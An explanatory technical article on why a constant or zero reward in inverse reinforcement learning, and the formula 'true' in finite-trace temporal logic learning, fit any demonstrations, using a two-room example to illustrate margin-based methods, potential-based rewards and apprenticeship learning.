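# The zero reward in inverse reinforcement learning and the formula "true" in temporal specification learning

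## Learning rewards and temporal formulas from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that recorded behaviour maximises. Temporal specification learning instead infers a formula that the behaviour satisfies, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In both cases, the learner is an algorithm that receives demonstrations and returns a description of the task. A demonstration is a recorded run by a driver, a helicopter pilot, another program or some other demonstrator, which the learner treats as an example of the task done well.

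People turn to demonstrations because doing a task is often easier than describing it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of driving, where anyone writing the reward by hand would have to list every behaviour that matters, from stopping at red lights to staying off the pavement, and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Recordings are easier to obtain. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that car makers can collect them from their own customers. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two uses for the learned reward. One is to train a machine that shares the expert's preferences, as in an early and well-known project that learned a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight. The other is to predict what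 someone else will do next, such as which route a taxi will take.

Both problems have a trivial answer that fits any demonstrations. For rewards, it is the reward that is 0 everywhere, and for formulas, it is the formula "true".

### The two-room example

A small example shows the difficulty. An agent takes three steps, each time going left into room A or right into room B, and its moves never fail. A run produces a trace, a finite sequence of states, actions or labels. Here the trace lists the rooms in order, so ABA means left, right, left. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible traces: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB, BBA and BBB.

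A demonstrator performs four runs, each recorded as AAA. The runs are consistent with the task "stay in room A", which is the natural guess, but also with "visit room A at least once", with "start in room A and then do as you like", and with having no task at all.

### Decision processes, policies and values

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of

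- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state, or to each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count;
- a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and a horizon, the number of steps in a run.

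"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Many textbook results assume an infinite horizon, but Gleave and Toyer's definition also allows a finite one. This suits the two-room example, which has a horizon of 3, short enough that γ can be 1.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. With a finite horizon, it may also depend on the time step. Together with the transition probabilities, a policy determines the probability of every trace, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the agent goes left with probability 0.9 at every step, it produces AAA with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and ABA with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081.

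The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A reward of 1 at each of three steps adds up to 3 when γ is 1 and to 2.71 when γ is 0.9. The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s once and follows π afterwards:

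Q^π(s, a) = expected value of [ R + γ V^π(s′) ]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. An equivalent test, Bellman's optimality condition, is that in every state the action the policy takes has a Q-value at least as high as that of any other action.

Suppose the agent in the two-room example earns 1 each time it enters room A and 0 each time it enters room B. Under the policy "always go left", the value at the start is 3. The Q-value at the start is 1 + 2 = 3 for going left and 0 + 2 = 2 for going right. Going left is also better by 1 at the second and third steps, so "always go left" is the only optimal policy under this reward.

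### The inverse problem for rewards

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from observed optimal behaviour and the rest of the decision process. They treated three versions. In the simplest, the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and there are finitely many states, so the reward is a table with one entry per state. When the state space is too large for a table, the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, such as the average speed of a car, and the learner looks for the weights. In the version they call more realistic, the learner sees only a finite set of recorded runs. The four AAA runs are data of this kind.

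For the finite version with a known policy and γ below 1, the requirement that the policy be optimal becomes a set of linear inequalities. Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a column vector R with one entry per state. Let a₁ be the demonstrator's action in every state, renaming actions where necessary. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a.

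1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Taking a₁ and taking a earn the same reward in the current state, so their Q-values differ only in where the agent goes next. The difference is γ(P₁ − Pₐ)V.
3. The policy is optimal exactly when that difference is never negative. A positive γ does not affect the sign and drops out.

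What remains is the condition

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁,

with one inequality for each state. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as both necessary and sufficient. It is a convenient condition, because the unknown R enters only linearly and standard linear programming can search through the rewards that meet it.

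Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward rather than copying the policy because the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain that the reward transfers better because even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies. If someone swaps the two doors so that going left leads to room B, an agent that copied "always go left" will end up in the wrong room, but an agent that learned "room A is worth 1" will work out that it should now go right. This argument assumes that the learner recovered a reward with some content.

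### Temporal formulas on finite traces

Rewards of this kind score one step at a time, but many tasks can't be scored that way. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot on a grid that must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it has stepped into blue water, it must also cross a brown drying tile before it recharges. Whether the robot may enter a yellow tile therefore depends on where it has been, and a reward based only on the current tile cannot express that. A designer can add the history to the state, but in general the number of states then grows exponentially.

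In the same work, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an example of a learned reward going wrong. On a simpler grid with only lava and recharging tiles, they learned a reward from demonstrations, and an agent maximising it avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharging tile and kept the same reward, the path with the highest discounted reward ran through the lava.

Linear temporal logic can state conditions on a whole run directly. Computer scientists first proposed it as a specification language for concurrent programs and interpreted it over infinite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the version for finite traces, usually abbreviated LTLf. Its basic ingredients are labels that are true or false at each step; in the two-room example these are A and B. Formulas combine labels with "not",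 "and", "or" and "implies", and with four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next φ") holds at a step if there is a following step and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at a step if ψ holds then or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that point.
- F φ ("finally φ") holds at a step if φ holds then or at some later step. It is shorthand for "true U φ".
- G φ ("globally φ") holds at a step if φ holds then and at every later step up to the end. It is shorthand for "not F not φ".

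A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step. The formula "true", also written ⊤, holds at every step of every trace. For the two-room example this gives:

| Formula | Read aloud | Traces that satisfy it, out of 8 | Does AAA satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G A | "At every step the agent is in room A." | 1 (AAA) | yes |
| X A | "At the next step, here the second, the agent is in room A." | 4 | yes |
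| F A | "At some step the agent is in room A." | 7 (all but BBB) | yes |
| A U B | "The agent is in room A until it is in room B." | 7 (all but AAA) | no |
| true | "Anything may happen." | 8 | yes |

In the row for A U B, AAA fails because "until" in this logic requires the agent to reach room B at some point. BBB passes because the agent is in room B at the first step, so nothing has to hold before then.

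On a finite trace, X A is false at the last step whatever the agent does, because there is no next step. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, write this operator as X! and use plain X for a weaker version that is true at the last step. On an infinite sequence, G F A requires the agent to keep returning to room A forever, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it requires only that the last step be in room A.

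### Inferring a formula from positive demonstrations

In the standard version of the learning problem, as Bathie and colleagues define it, the learner is given a finite set of positive traces and a finite set of negative traces, and must find the smallest formula that all the positive traces satisfy and none of the negative ones do. Suppose the positive traces are aabaa and baaa, and the negative ones are abab and aab. Both positive traces satisfy the formula X a, but so does aab, which rules it out. The formula G F a, "the trace ends in a", separates the two sets. Any negative trace rules out the formula "true", because every trace satisfies it.

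But negative traces are often missing. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) mention medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting negative examples could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. They also mention black-box systems. Someone who can run such a system but not inspect it sees what it does, without getting a list of what it cannot do. Demonstrations often lack negative examples because a person asked to show how to do a task well does not usually also record ways of doing it badly.

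In the remaining positive-only problem, we are given a finite set of demonstrations and a class of candidate formulas, and we must find a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that describes the task. The first requirement is exact enough for a computer to check, but the second does not yet have a mathematical definition, which is why Roy and colleagues call the problem ill-posed.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, set this problem in a Markov decision process without a reward, adding a function that lists the labels true in each state. Their learner looks for a formula that explains the observed runs well and succinctly. They liken inferring a formula to inverse reinforcement learning, and planning to satisfy one to ordinary reinforcement learning. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues connect specifications and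 rewards more directly. They define a specification as a set of traces of fixed length, with "true" as the set of all such traces, and treat it as a reward that gives 1 to runs in the set and 0 to all others. An agent that maximises this reward on average therefore maximises its chance of satisfying the specification.

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity for either rewards or formulas. Another thousand runs reading AAA would leave G A, F A and "true" all consistent with the data. For rewards, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. For formulas, Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by Gold that, for classes of models that include LTLf formulas, no learner can be sure of eventually identifying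 the right one from positive examples alone. A learner therefore needs some criterion besides fitting the demonstrations to rule out the trivial answers and find one that is informative about the task. Researchers have tried margins, comparison with random behaviour, entropy, prior probabilities and a preference for formulas that allow few traces.

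## Why a constant reward and the formula "true" fit every demonstration

Suppose an agent earns the same reward c at every step, whatever it does. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, the return of any run is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

This sum does not depend on the agent's choices, so every policy has the value c/(1 − γ) in every state. All policies are therefore optimal, including the demonstrator's. If c is 5 and γ is 0.9, an agent that always goes left has an expected return of 50, and so does one that tosses a coin at each step. The same is true for a fixed finite horizon, though the total differs. Over three undiscounted steps with a reward of 5 per step, each of the eight traces in the two-room example earns 15.

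The formula "true" holds at every step of every trace, so every trace satisfies it, including any trace a demonstration produces.

Neither proof uses any fact about the demonstrations. A learner could answer "zero reward" or "true" before seeing any data, and no demonstration would contradict it. Four runs of AAA fit both answers, and so would four runs of BAB or four runs with nothing in common.

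### The zero reward in Ng and Russell's condition

The same fact shows up in Ng and Russell's linear condition, which a reward meets exactly when the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

If R is zero, the left side is a column of zeros whatever the matrices are, and the condition holds with equality. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a short proof that the same holds for other constants. Let **c** be the column whose entries all equal c, and let v be the left side of the condition when R = **c**.

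1. Each row of a transition matrix consists of probabilities that add up to 1, so P₁**c** = **c** and Pₐ**c** = **c**.
2. The inverse matrix satisfies (I − γP₁)⁻¹ = I + (I − γP₁)⁻¹γP₁. Applying both sides to **c** gives (I − γP₁)⁻¹**c** = **c** + γ(I − γP₁)⁻¹**c**.
3. Multiplying by (P₁ − Pₐ) turns the first term on the right into **c** − **c** = 0 and the second into γv. Hence v = γv, and since γ is below 1, v must be 0.

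Each row of the condition compares the demonstrator's action with an alternative in one state, and a row is zero when the two actions are equally good. A constant reward makes every row zero.

A version of the two-room example that runs forever shows how these rewards compare with the others. Let γ be 0.9, let the reward depend only on the room, and let the demonstrator always go left. Then V(A) = R(A) + 0.9V(A), so V(A) = 10R(A), and V(B) = R(B) + 0.9V(A) = R(B) + 9R(A). Going left leads to A and going right leads to B, so going left is optimal when V(A) ≥ V(B), which simplifies to R(A) ≥ R(B).

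The feasible reward set contains all rewards under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. It is therefore the half of the plane of possible pairs (R(A), R(B)) where R(A) ≥ R(B), and the constant rewards form its edge. For a demonstrator who always goes right, the feasible set is the opposite half, R(B) ≥ R(A), with the same edge. The two demonstrators never make the same move, and only the constant rewards fit them both.

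### "True" as a constant reward

The zero reward and "true" are closely related. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turn a specification into a reward that is 1 for traces that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. Every trace satisfies "true", so its reward is a constant 1, given once per run instead of once per step. The constant is 1 rather than 0, but its size doesn't affect which policies are optimal. In the two-room example, a reward of 1/3 at each of the three steps gives every trace the same total of 1.

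Under the 0/1 reward, a policy's average reward is its probability of satisfying the formula. The formula G A means "at every step the agent is in room A". An agent that always goes left satisfies it with probability 1, and one that tosses a coin satisfies it with probability 1/8. Every policy satisfies "true" with probability 1.

A formula can be trivial even if it looks like a rule. G (A or B) requires the agent to be in one of the two rooms at every step, but the agent can't be anywhere else in this building. All eight traces satisfy the formula, so its 0/1 reward is also the constant 1. Removing "true" from the list of candidates would still leave formulas like this one.

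### Potential-based rewards

Rewards can be trivial in disguise too. Take any function V that assigns a number to each state, and set the reward for taking action a in state s to

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that the action may lead to. At each step the agent gains the number attached to the state it leaves and pays the discounted number attached to the state it enters. Over a whole run, the payments cancel the later gains:

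V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + γ²V(s₂) − … = V(s₀).

When moves are random, the cancellation holds on average. Only the number for the starting state remains, and the agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy is optimal.

In the endless two-room example with γ = 0.9, let V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0. The rewards are:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| stay in A | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| go from A to B | 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10 |
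| go from B to A | 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 |
| stay in B | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

An agent that starts in room A earns the same total whether it stays or leaves, though someone reading this table might conclude that the task is to get out of A. If it stays forever, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it leaves at once and stays away, it earns 10 and then nothing. If it leaves, comes straight back and then stays, it earns 10 − 8.1 + 8.1 = 10.

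Ng, Harada and Russell studied rewards of this kind in 1999 for a different purpose. Designers often add small bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn faster, but they don't want the bonuses to change the optimal policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that a bonus built from a potential, the paper's name for a function like V, never changes the optimal policy. It also shows that any other kind of bonus may change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Adding a potential-based bonus to the zero reward gives a trivial reward.

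For rewards that depend on the state and the action, this formula covers every trivial case. If every policy is optimal, then every action in a state has a Q-value equal to the state's value. So R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] = V(s) for every action, and rearranging gives the formula above. The constant reward c is the special case in which V is c/(1 − γ) everywhere. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove a matching result for individual runs. If any two infinite runs from the same start earn the same return, the reward must come from a potential.

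A reward can also fit every demonstration when it depends on which state the agent lands in. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward trivial if all policies have the same expected return. They obtain non-constant trivial rewards from constant ones by adding potential-based terms and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Suppose a fair coin is tossed after every step and the agent earns 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The average is 0 whatever the agent does, so the reward is trivial. It would stop being trivial if one action made heads more likely.

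Whether a formula excludes any behavior can depend on the environment in the same way. For example, "the agent never changes floor" excludes nothing in a building with one floor, but it does exclude some behavior in a building with stairs.

Potential-based rewards also need more care than constants when the horizon is finite. After T steps the sum no longer cancels completely, and the return is V(s₀) − γᵀV(s_T), which Jenner and colleagues give with the signs reversed. With the rewards in the table, an agent that starts in A and makes three moves earns 2.71 if it ends in A and 10 if it ends in B, so its choices affect the return again. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. A constant reward needs no such correction if every run has the same length.

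### When the agent can end the run early

If the agent can choose when to stop, its behaviour affects its return even under a constant reward c, because a run of T steps earns c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c. The best policy is to continue for as long as possible when c is positive and to stop at the first opportunity when c is negative. Zero is then the only constant reward that makes every policy optimal.

The exception comes from how programs treat the end of a run. They commonly add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the run ends and never leaves. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that many learning methods implicitly give this state a reward of zero. The reward is then c before the end and 0 afterwards, so it is not constant. If the agent kept earning c in the absorbing state, all policies would tie again.

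Suppose the agent in the two-room example may leave the building after any step. A reward of 1 per step makes it stay for all three steps, and a reward of −1 makes it leave after the first. Four demonstrations of AAA are consistent with the reward of 1 and rule out −1. But BBB earns as much as AAA under the reward of 1, so the learner knows that the demonstrator wants to stay in the building but not whether it prefers one room to the other.

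Kostrikov and colleagues show how this can spoil a real learning method. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and rewards the learner for steps classified as the demonstrator's. In one common form, this reward is never negative. In their example, the demonstrator goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, where the run ends. The learner can follow this route or return once from the second state to the first before finishing. The return step earns almost nothing, but the detour lets the learner collect the first step's reward twice. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is better only if the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the final step's. With the fully trained classifier in the example, it is about 63%, so the learner gets more reward by looping than by copying the demonstrator.

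A constant reward can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for methods that learn from demonstrations, includes two tasks that show this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the run. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method with a built-in bias towards negative rewards will do well on the second task and badly on the first, whatever it has learned.

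The documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, makes the same criticism of two popular benchmarks. In CartPole the run ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A learner can solve either one by finding only the sign of the reward. Several of the library's reward-learning and imitation methods stop with an error by default if a user trains them on runs of varying length. This precaution is sensible because a high score on such a task is weak evidence that a method has learned more about the reward than its sign.

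### Fixing the scale of the reward

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal, so a learner can fix the reward's scale without losing anything important. Fixing the scale can rule out the zero reward, but other constant rewards can remain, and they also fit every demonstration. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires all rewards to be at least 0 and to add up to 1. The zero reward fails this requirement, but a reward that gives every state-action pair the same value satisfies it. With |S| states and |A| actions, that value is 1/(|S||A|), or 1/4 in the two-room example.

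Kim and colleagues work with several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far its behaviour may fall short of optimal. The constant reward meets every limit because every behaviour is optimal under it. They warn that a linear programming solver may return this kind of reward, depending on the objective and how it breaks ties.

A learned reward can do worse than a constant one. In one experiment, a small language model was trained on arithmetic tasks with data from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. The test measured how often the learned scores ranked the best response above a slightly flawed one. A constant reward would get 0.5. The baseline, a version of maximum entropy learning, averaged 0.323 because it had learned to give higher scores to the demonstrators' mistakes.

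Under a stricter rule, the smallest reward must be 0 and the largest must be 1. Amin and Singh use this rule for rewards that depend only on the state. No constant reward can meet it, but potential-based rewards can when the reward also depends on the move. For example, adding 9 to every entry in the table above and dividing the results by 19 gives 10/19, 1, 0 and 9/19, and every policy is still optimal.

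Skalse and Abate's method does identify every trivial reward. It takes all the rewards that differ from a given one only by potential-based terms or by the reshuffling of outcomes described above, and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. The result is zero exactly when the given reward is trivial. The method requires the transition probabilities, and it gives no reason to prefer one non-trivial reward that fits the demonstrations over another.

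### Watching the agent in other environments

Watching the same agent in different environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Amin and Singh study an observer who chooses these environments. The states stay the same, but the observer changes where the actions lead and sees an optimal policy each time. If the observer may choose any transition probabilities, a small number of experiments is enough to recover a non-constant reward up to its scale and an added constant.

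But no choice of environments can rule out the zero reward. Each experiment adds a set of inequalities of the form (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, whose matrices depend on the environment and the observed policy. R = 0 satisfies all of them. If the observer swaps the doors in the two-room example, an agent that prefers room A will start going right. The new observation again gives R(A) ≥ R(B), which constant rewards satisfy with equality. The formula "true" can't be ruled out either, because every trace in every environment satisfies it.

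So no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise an agent whose reward is zero. Such an agent may do anything, including heading for room A under every arrangement of the doors. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise it would have to output "zero reward" for this behaviour, and would then be wrong about an agent that behaves identically but does prefer room A. Amin and Singh therefore define success as finding the right reward whenever the true one is not constant, and they accept any output when it is.

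Their result is about which rewards are possible, not how likely each one is. An agent with no preference could produce four runs of AAA, but if it chose each move by tossing a fair coin, the probability would be (1/8)⁴, or 1 in 4,096.

### Preferring simple answers

The natural rule of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data gives the wrong answers here. A common measure of a reward's complexity is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which tends to favour rewards with few non-zero entries. This sum is 0 for the zero reward and larger for any other. Since the zero reward is always in the feasible set, a learner that minimises this sum alone will always return it. Ng and Russell use the sum as a penalty, but they combine it with a term for how far the demonstrator outscores the alternatives.

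The same thing can happen in inverse optimisation, a neighbouring field that infers costs from decisions, such as the cost of each road from the routes that drivers take. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reports that the most common rule in the literature is to choose, among the costs that explain the decision, those closest to a prior guess. If every road has zero cost, every route is optimal, so the rule returns a prior guess of zero unchanged. A better guess can give a useful answer, but much of the information then comes from the guess.

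Preferring simple explanations does not help either when the learner does not know how the demonstrator turns its reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot recover both the reward and this relationship from one data set by choosing the pair that is simplest overall.

Roy and colleagues observe that a search for a concise formula that fits positive examples returns "true". If the search is over finite automata, which read a trace one symbol at a time and accept or reject it, it returns an automaton with a single state that accepts every trace.

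In the two-room example, the formulas "true" and A each have one symbol, and AAA satisfies both. A restricts only the first step, so a learner that excluded "true" and again took the shortest formula would conclude that the task is to start in room A and then do anything. The next shortest candidates include G A and F A, which have two symbols each. G A allows one trace and F A allows seven, but a preference for short formulas does not distinguish between them because they are the same length.

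## Rewards under which the demonstrator beats other policies by a margin

Under a constant reward, the demonstrator's policy is optimal because it ties with every other policy. Learners can avoid such ties by looking for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The amount by which it beats them is called the margin, which is always 0 under the zero reward.

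Multiplying a reward by a thousand also multiplies its margin by a thousand, so each of these methods has to limit the size of the reward. The methods differ in how they set this limit and in which other policies the demonstrator has to beat, and both choices affect which reward they return.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell compare the demonstrator's action in each state with the second-best action there. Their optimality condition already contains the necessary numbers, since each row gives the advantage of the demonstrator's action over one alternative in one state. The learner takes the smallest advantage in each state, adds these up over all states, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the whole program:

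maximise Σₛ minₐ [ (P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

Here a ranges over the actions other than the demonstrator's, and P₁(s) is the row of P₁ for state s. The L1 norm ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and λ sets its weight. The minimum is not linear, but the learner can replace it with one new variable per state that may not exceed any of the advantages in that state. Maximising the sum of these variables gives the same answer and requires only ordinary linear programming.

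According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the bound R_max stops the reward from growing without limit. If a reward scores above 0, doubling it doubles the score, so without the bound no reward would be best. The penalty is meant to favour rewards with few non-zero entries, which are easier to read.

In the endless two-room example, where the demonstrator always goes left, the advantage of going left is V(A) − V(B) = R(A) − R(B) in both rooms. The objective is therefore

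2(R(A) − R(B)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

With R_max = 1, some candidate rewards score as follows:

| R(A) | R(B) | Score when λ = 1 | Score when λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The zero reward always scores 0. Other constant rewards have no advantages to add up but are still penalized, so they score below 0 whenever λ is positive.

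### When the penalty brings the zero reward back

In the table, a non-trivial reward wins when λ is 1 and the zero reward wins when λ is 3. The change happens at λ = 2. The best rewards never have R(A) below 0 or R(B) above 0, and for such rewards the objective simplifies to (2 − λ)(R(A) − R(B)). When λ is below 2, a larger difference between the rooms increases the objective, so the rewards go to their bounds, 1 and −1. When λ is above 2, any difference lowers the objective, so the learner returns zero for both rooms. When λ is exactly 2, all rewards that meet these sign conditions tie.

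Every program of this kind has such a threshold. Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) reports Ng and Russell's general result that the best reward is bounded away from zero when λ is below some value λ₀ and is zero everywhere when λ is above it. The recommended setting is just below λ₀, which should give the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. A figure from Ng and Russell's experiments, which The Gradient reproduces, shows the learned reward becoming simpler as λ increases toward λ₀.

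Two rooms are too few to show that simplification, because the answer jumps straight from (1, −1) to (0, 0). Suppose there is a third room, C, and the agent can go to any room at each step. The demonstrator always goes to A. The second-best action is to go to the better of the other two rooms, so the objective becomes

3(R(A) − max(R(B), R(C))) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|).

Raising R(A) by 1 adds 3 to the sum of advantages and costs λ. To gain another 3, the learner has to lower both R(B) and R(C) by 1, which costs 2λ. The answer therefore changes twice:

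| λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row has a reward in a single room, which is the kind of answer Ng and Russell want. It has the same optimal policies as the row above it, since doubling it and subtracting 1 gives (1, −1, −1). Here the penalty makes the reward easier to read without changing the optimal policies, until λ passes 3 and the reward becomes zero everywhere.

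Duplicate actions can also bring back the zero reward. Suppose the two-room agent has another action, "go left slowly", with exactly the same effect as "go left". The second-best action is then always as good as the demonstrator's, so the smallest advantage is 0 in both rooms under every reward in the feasible set. No reward can increase the program's objective, and with any positive λ the program returns the zero reward. A designer can merge obvious duplicates, but in a large environment many actions may have nearly the same effect.

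### Features and recorded runs

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Ng and Russell keep each weight between −1 and 1 and check the advantages only in a sample of states. Because there may be no non-zero weights that make the demonstrator optimal, they drop the requirement that it be optimal and count negative advantages double. Fischer notes that Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically.

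The zero reward still scores 0 under this rule, and sometimes no other reward scores higher. Suppose the only feature has weight α and gives the demonstrator's action an advantage of α in one sampled state and −α in another. If α is 1, the score is 1 − 2 = −1. If α is −1, the advantages switch signs and the score is again −1. The best weight is 0. This is a reasonable output if the feature has nothing to do with the task, but the learner would also produce it if the designer had left out the feature that matters.

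When only recorded runs are available and the demonstrator's policy is unknown, the learner compares whole policies. It starts with a randomly generated policy and chooses reward weights that maximise the margin by which the demonstrator outperforms that policy, again counting a shortfall double. It then computes an optimal policy for the resulting reward, adds it to the policies it compares with the demonstrator, and chooses new weights. The Brown slides call this algorithm impractical but an important first step.

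In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) reformulate Ng and Russell's original program for CVXPY, a modelling language for convex optimisation. They point out that most later methods pose inverse reinforcement learning as a non-convex problem, which causes difficulties when users need robust and reproducible answers. In a convex problem, a solver cannot get stuck at an answer that is only better than its neighbours. It can still return the zero reward if λ is too large, because zero is then the best answer.

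Fixing the margin in advance avoids this. Komanduru and Honorio propose a support vector machine with an L1 penalty. Support vector machines are a standard method for separating two groups of points. In their basic form, they require a margin of, say, 1 and find the smallest solution that achieves it. In the two-room example, this means minimising |R(A)| + |R(B)| while keeping R(A) − R(B) at 1 or more. This requirement excludes the zero reward, however strongly the learner prefers small rewards. The smallest possible sum is 1, and (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) all achieve it. With the duplicate action, the problem has no solution, because no reward gives "go left" a lead of 1 over an identical action.

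### Abbeel and Ng's margin over earlier policies

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the growing list of rival policies but aim for good behaviour instead of the right reward. They describe each policy by its feature expectations μ(π), the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, the value of the policy is w · μ(π). The learner estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations. Then it repeats the following steps:

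1. Find the weights w and the largest margin t such that w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(π) + t for every policy π found so far. The length of w, √(w₁² + w₂² + …), may not exceed 1.
2. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward with weights w and add it to the list.

Setting w = 0 gives t = 0, so the zero reward is not chosen if some other weights give the demonstrator a positive margin over every policy on the list. The limit on the length of w makes the problem a quadratic program instead of a linear one. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates μ_E from the feature expectations of the listed policies.

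In the three-step version of the two-room example, if the features count the steps in each room, then μ_E = (3, 0). If the first policy is "always go right", its feature expectations are (0, 3), and the best weights are about (0.71, −0.71), with a margin of 4.24. The optimal policy for these weights is "always go left", which has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, (3, 0). No weights can then give the demonstrator a lead over both policies, so the largest margin is 0 and the algorithm stops. The weights (0.71, −0.71), the zero reward and every other constant reward all give this margin of 0.

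So the algorithm stops when it can no longer find a reward that gives the demonstrator a noticeably larger margin than the zero reward does. This is harmless for Abbeel and Ng's purpose. If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, its value is within ε of the demonstrator's under every reward whose weights have length at most 1, so the learner does not need to know which of these rewards is the true one. To get such a policy, the learner may have to mix several policies from its list, choosing one at random before each run. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

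They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, the algorithm comes within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The formula gives about 1,750 runs for two features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence. That number covers the worst case, and the algorithm often needs far fewer. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced each style from its single recording. The researchers picked the final policy by inspection after 30 rounds. They had not specified a true reward, so they could not measure performance against one.

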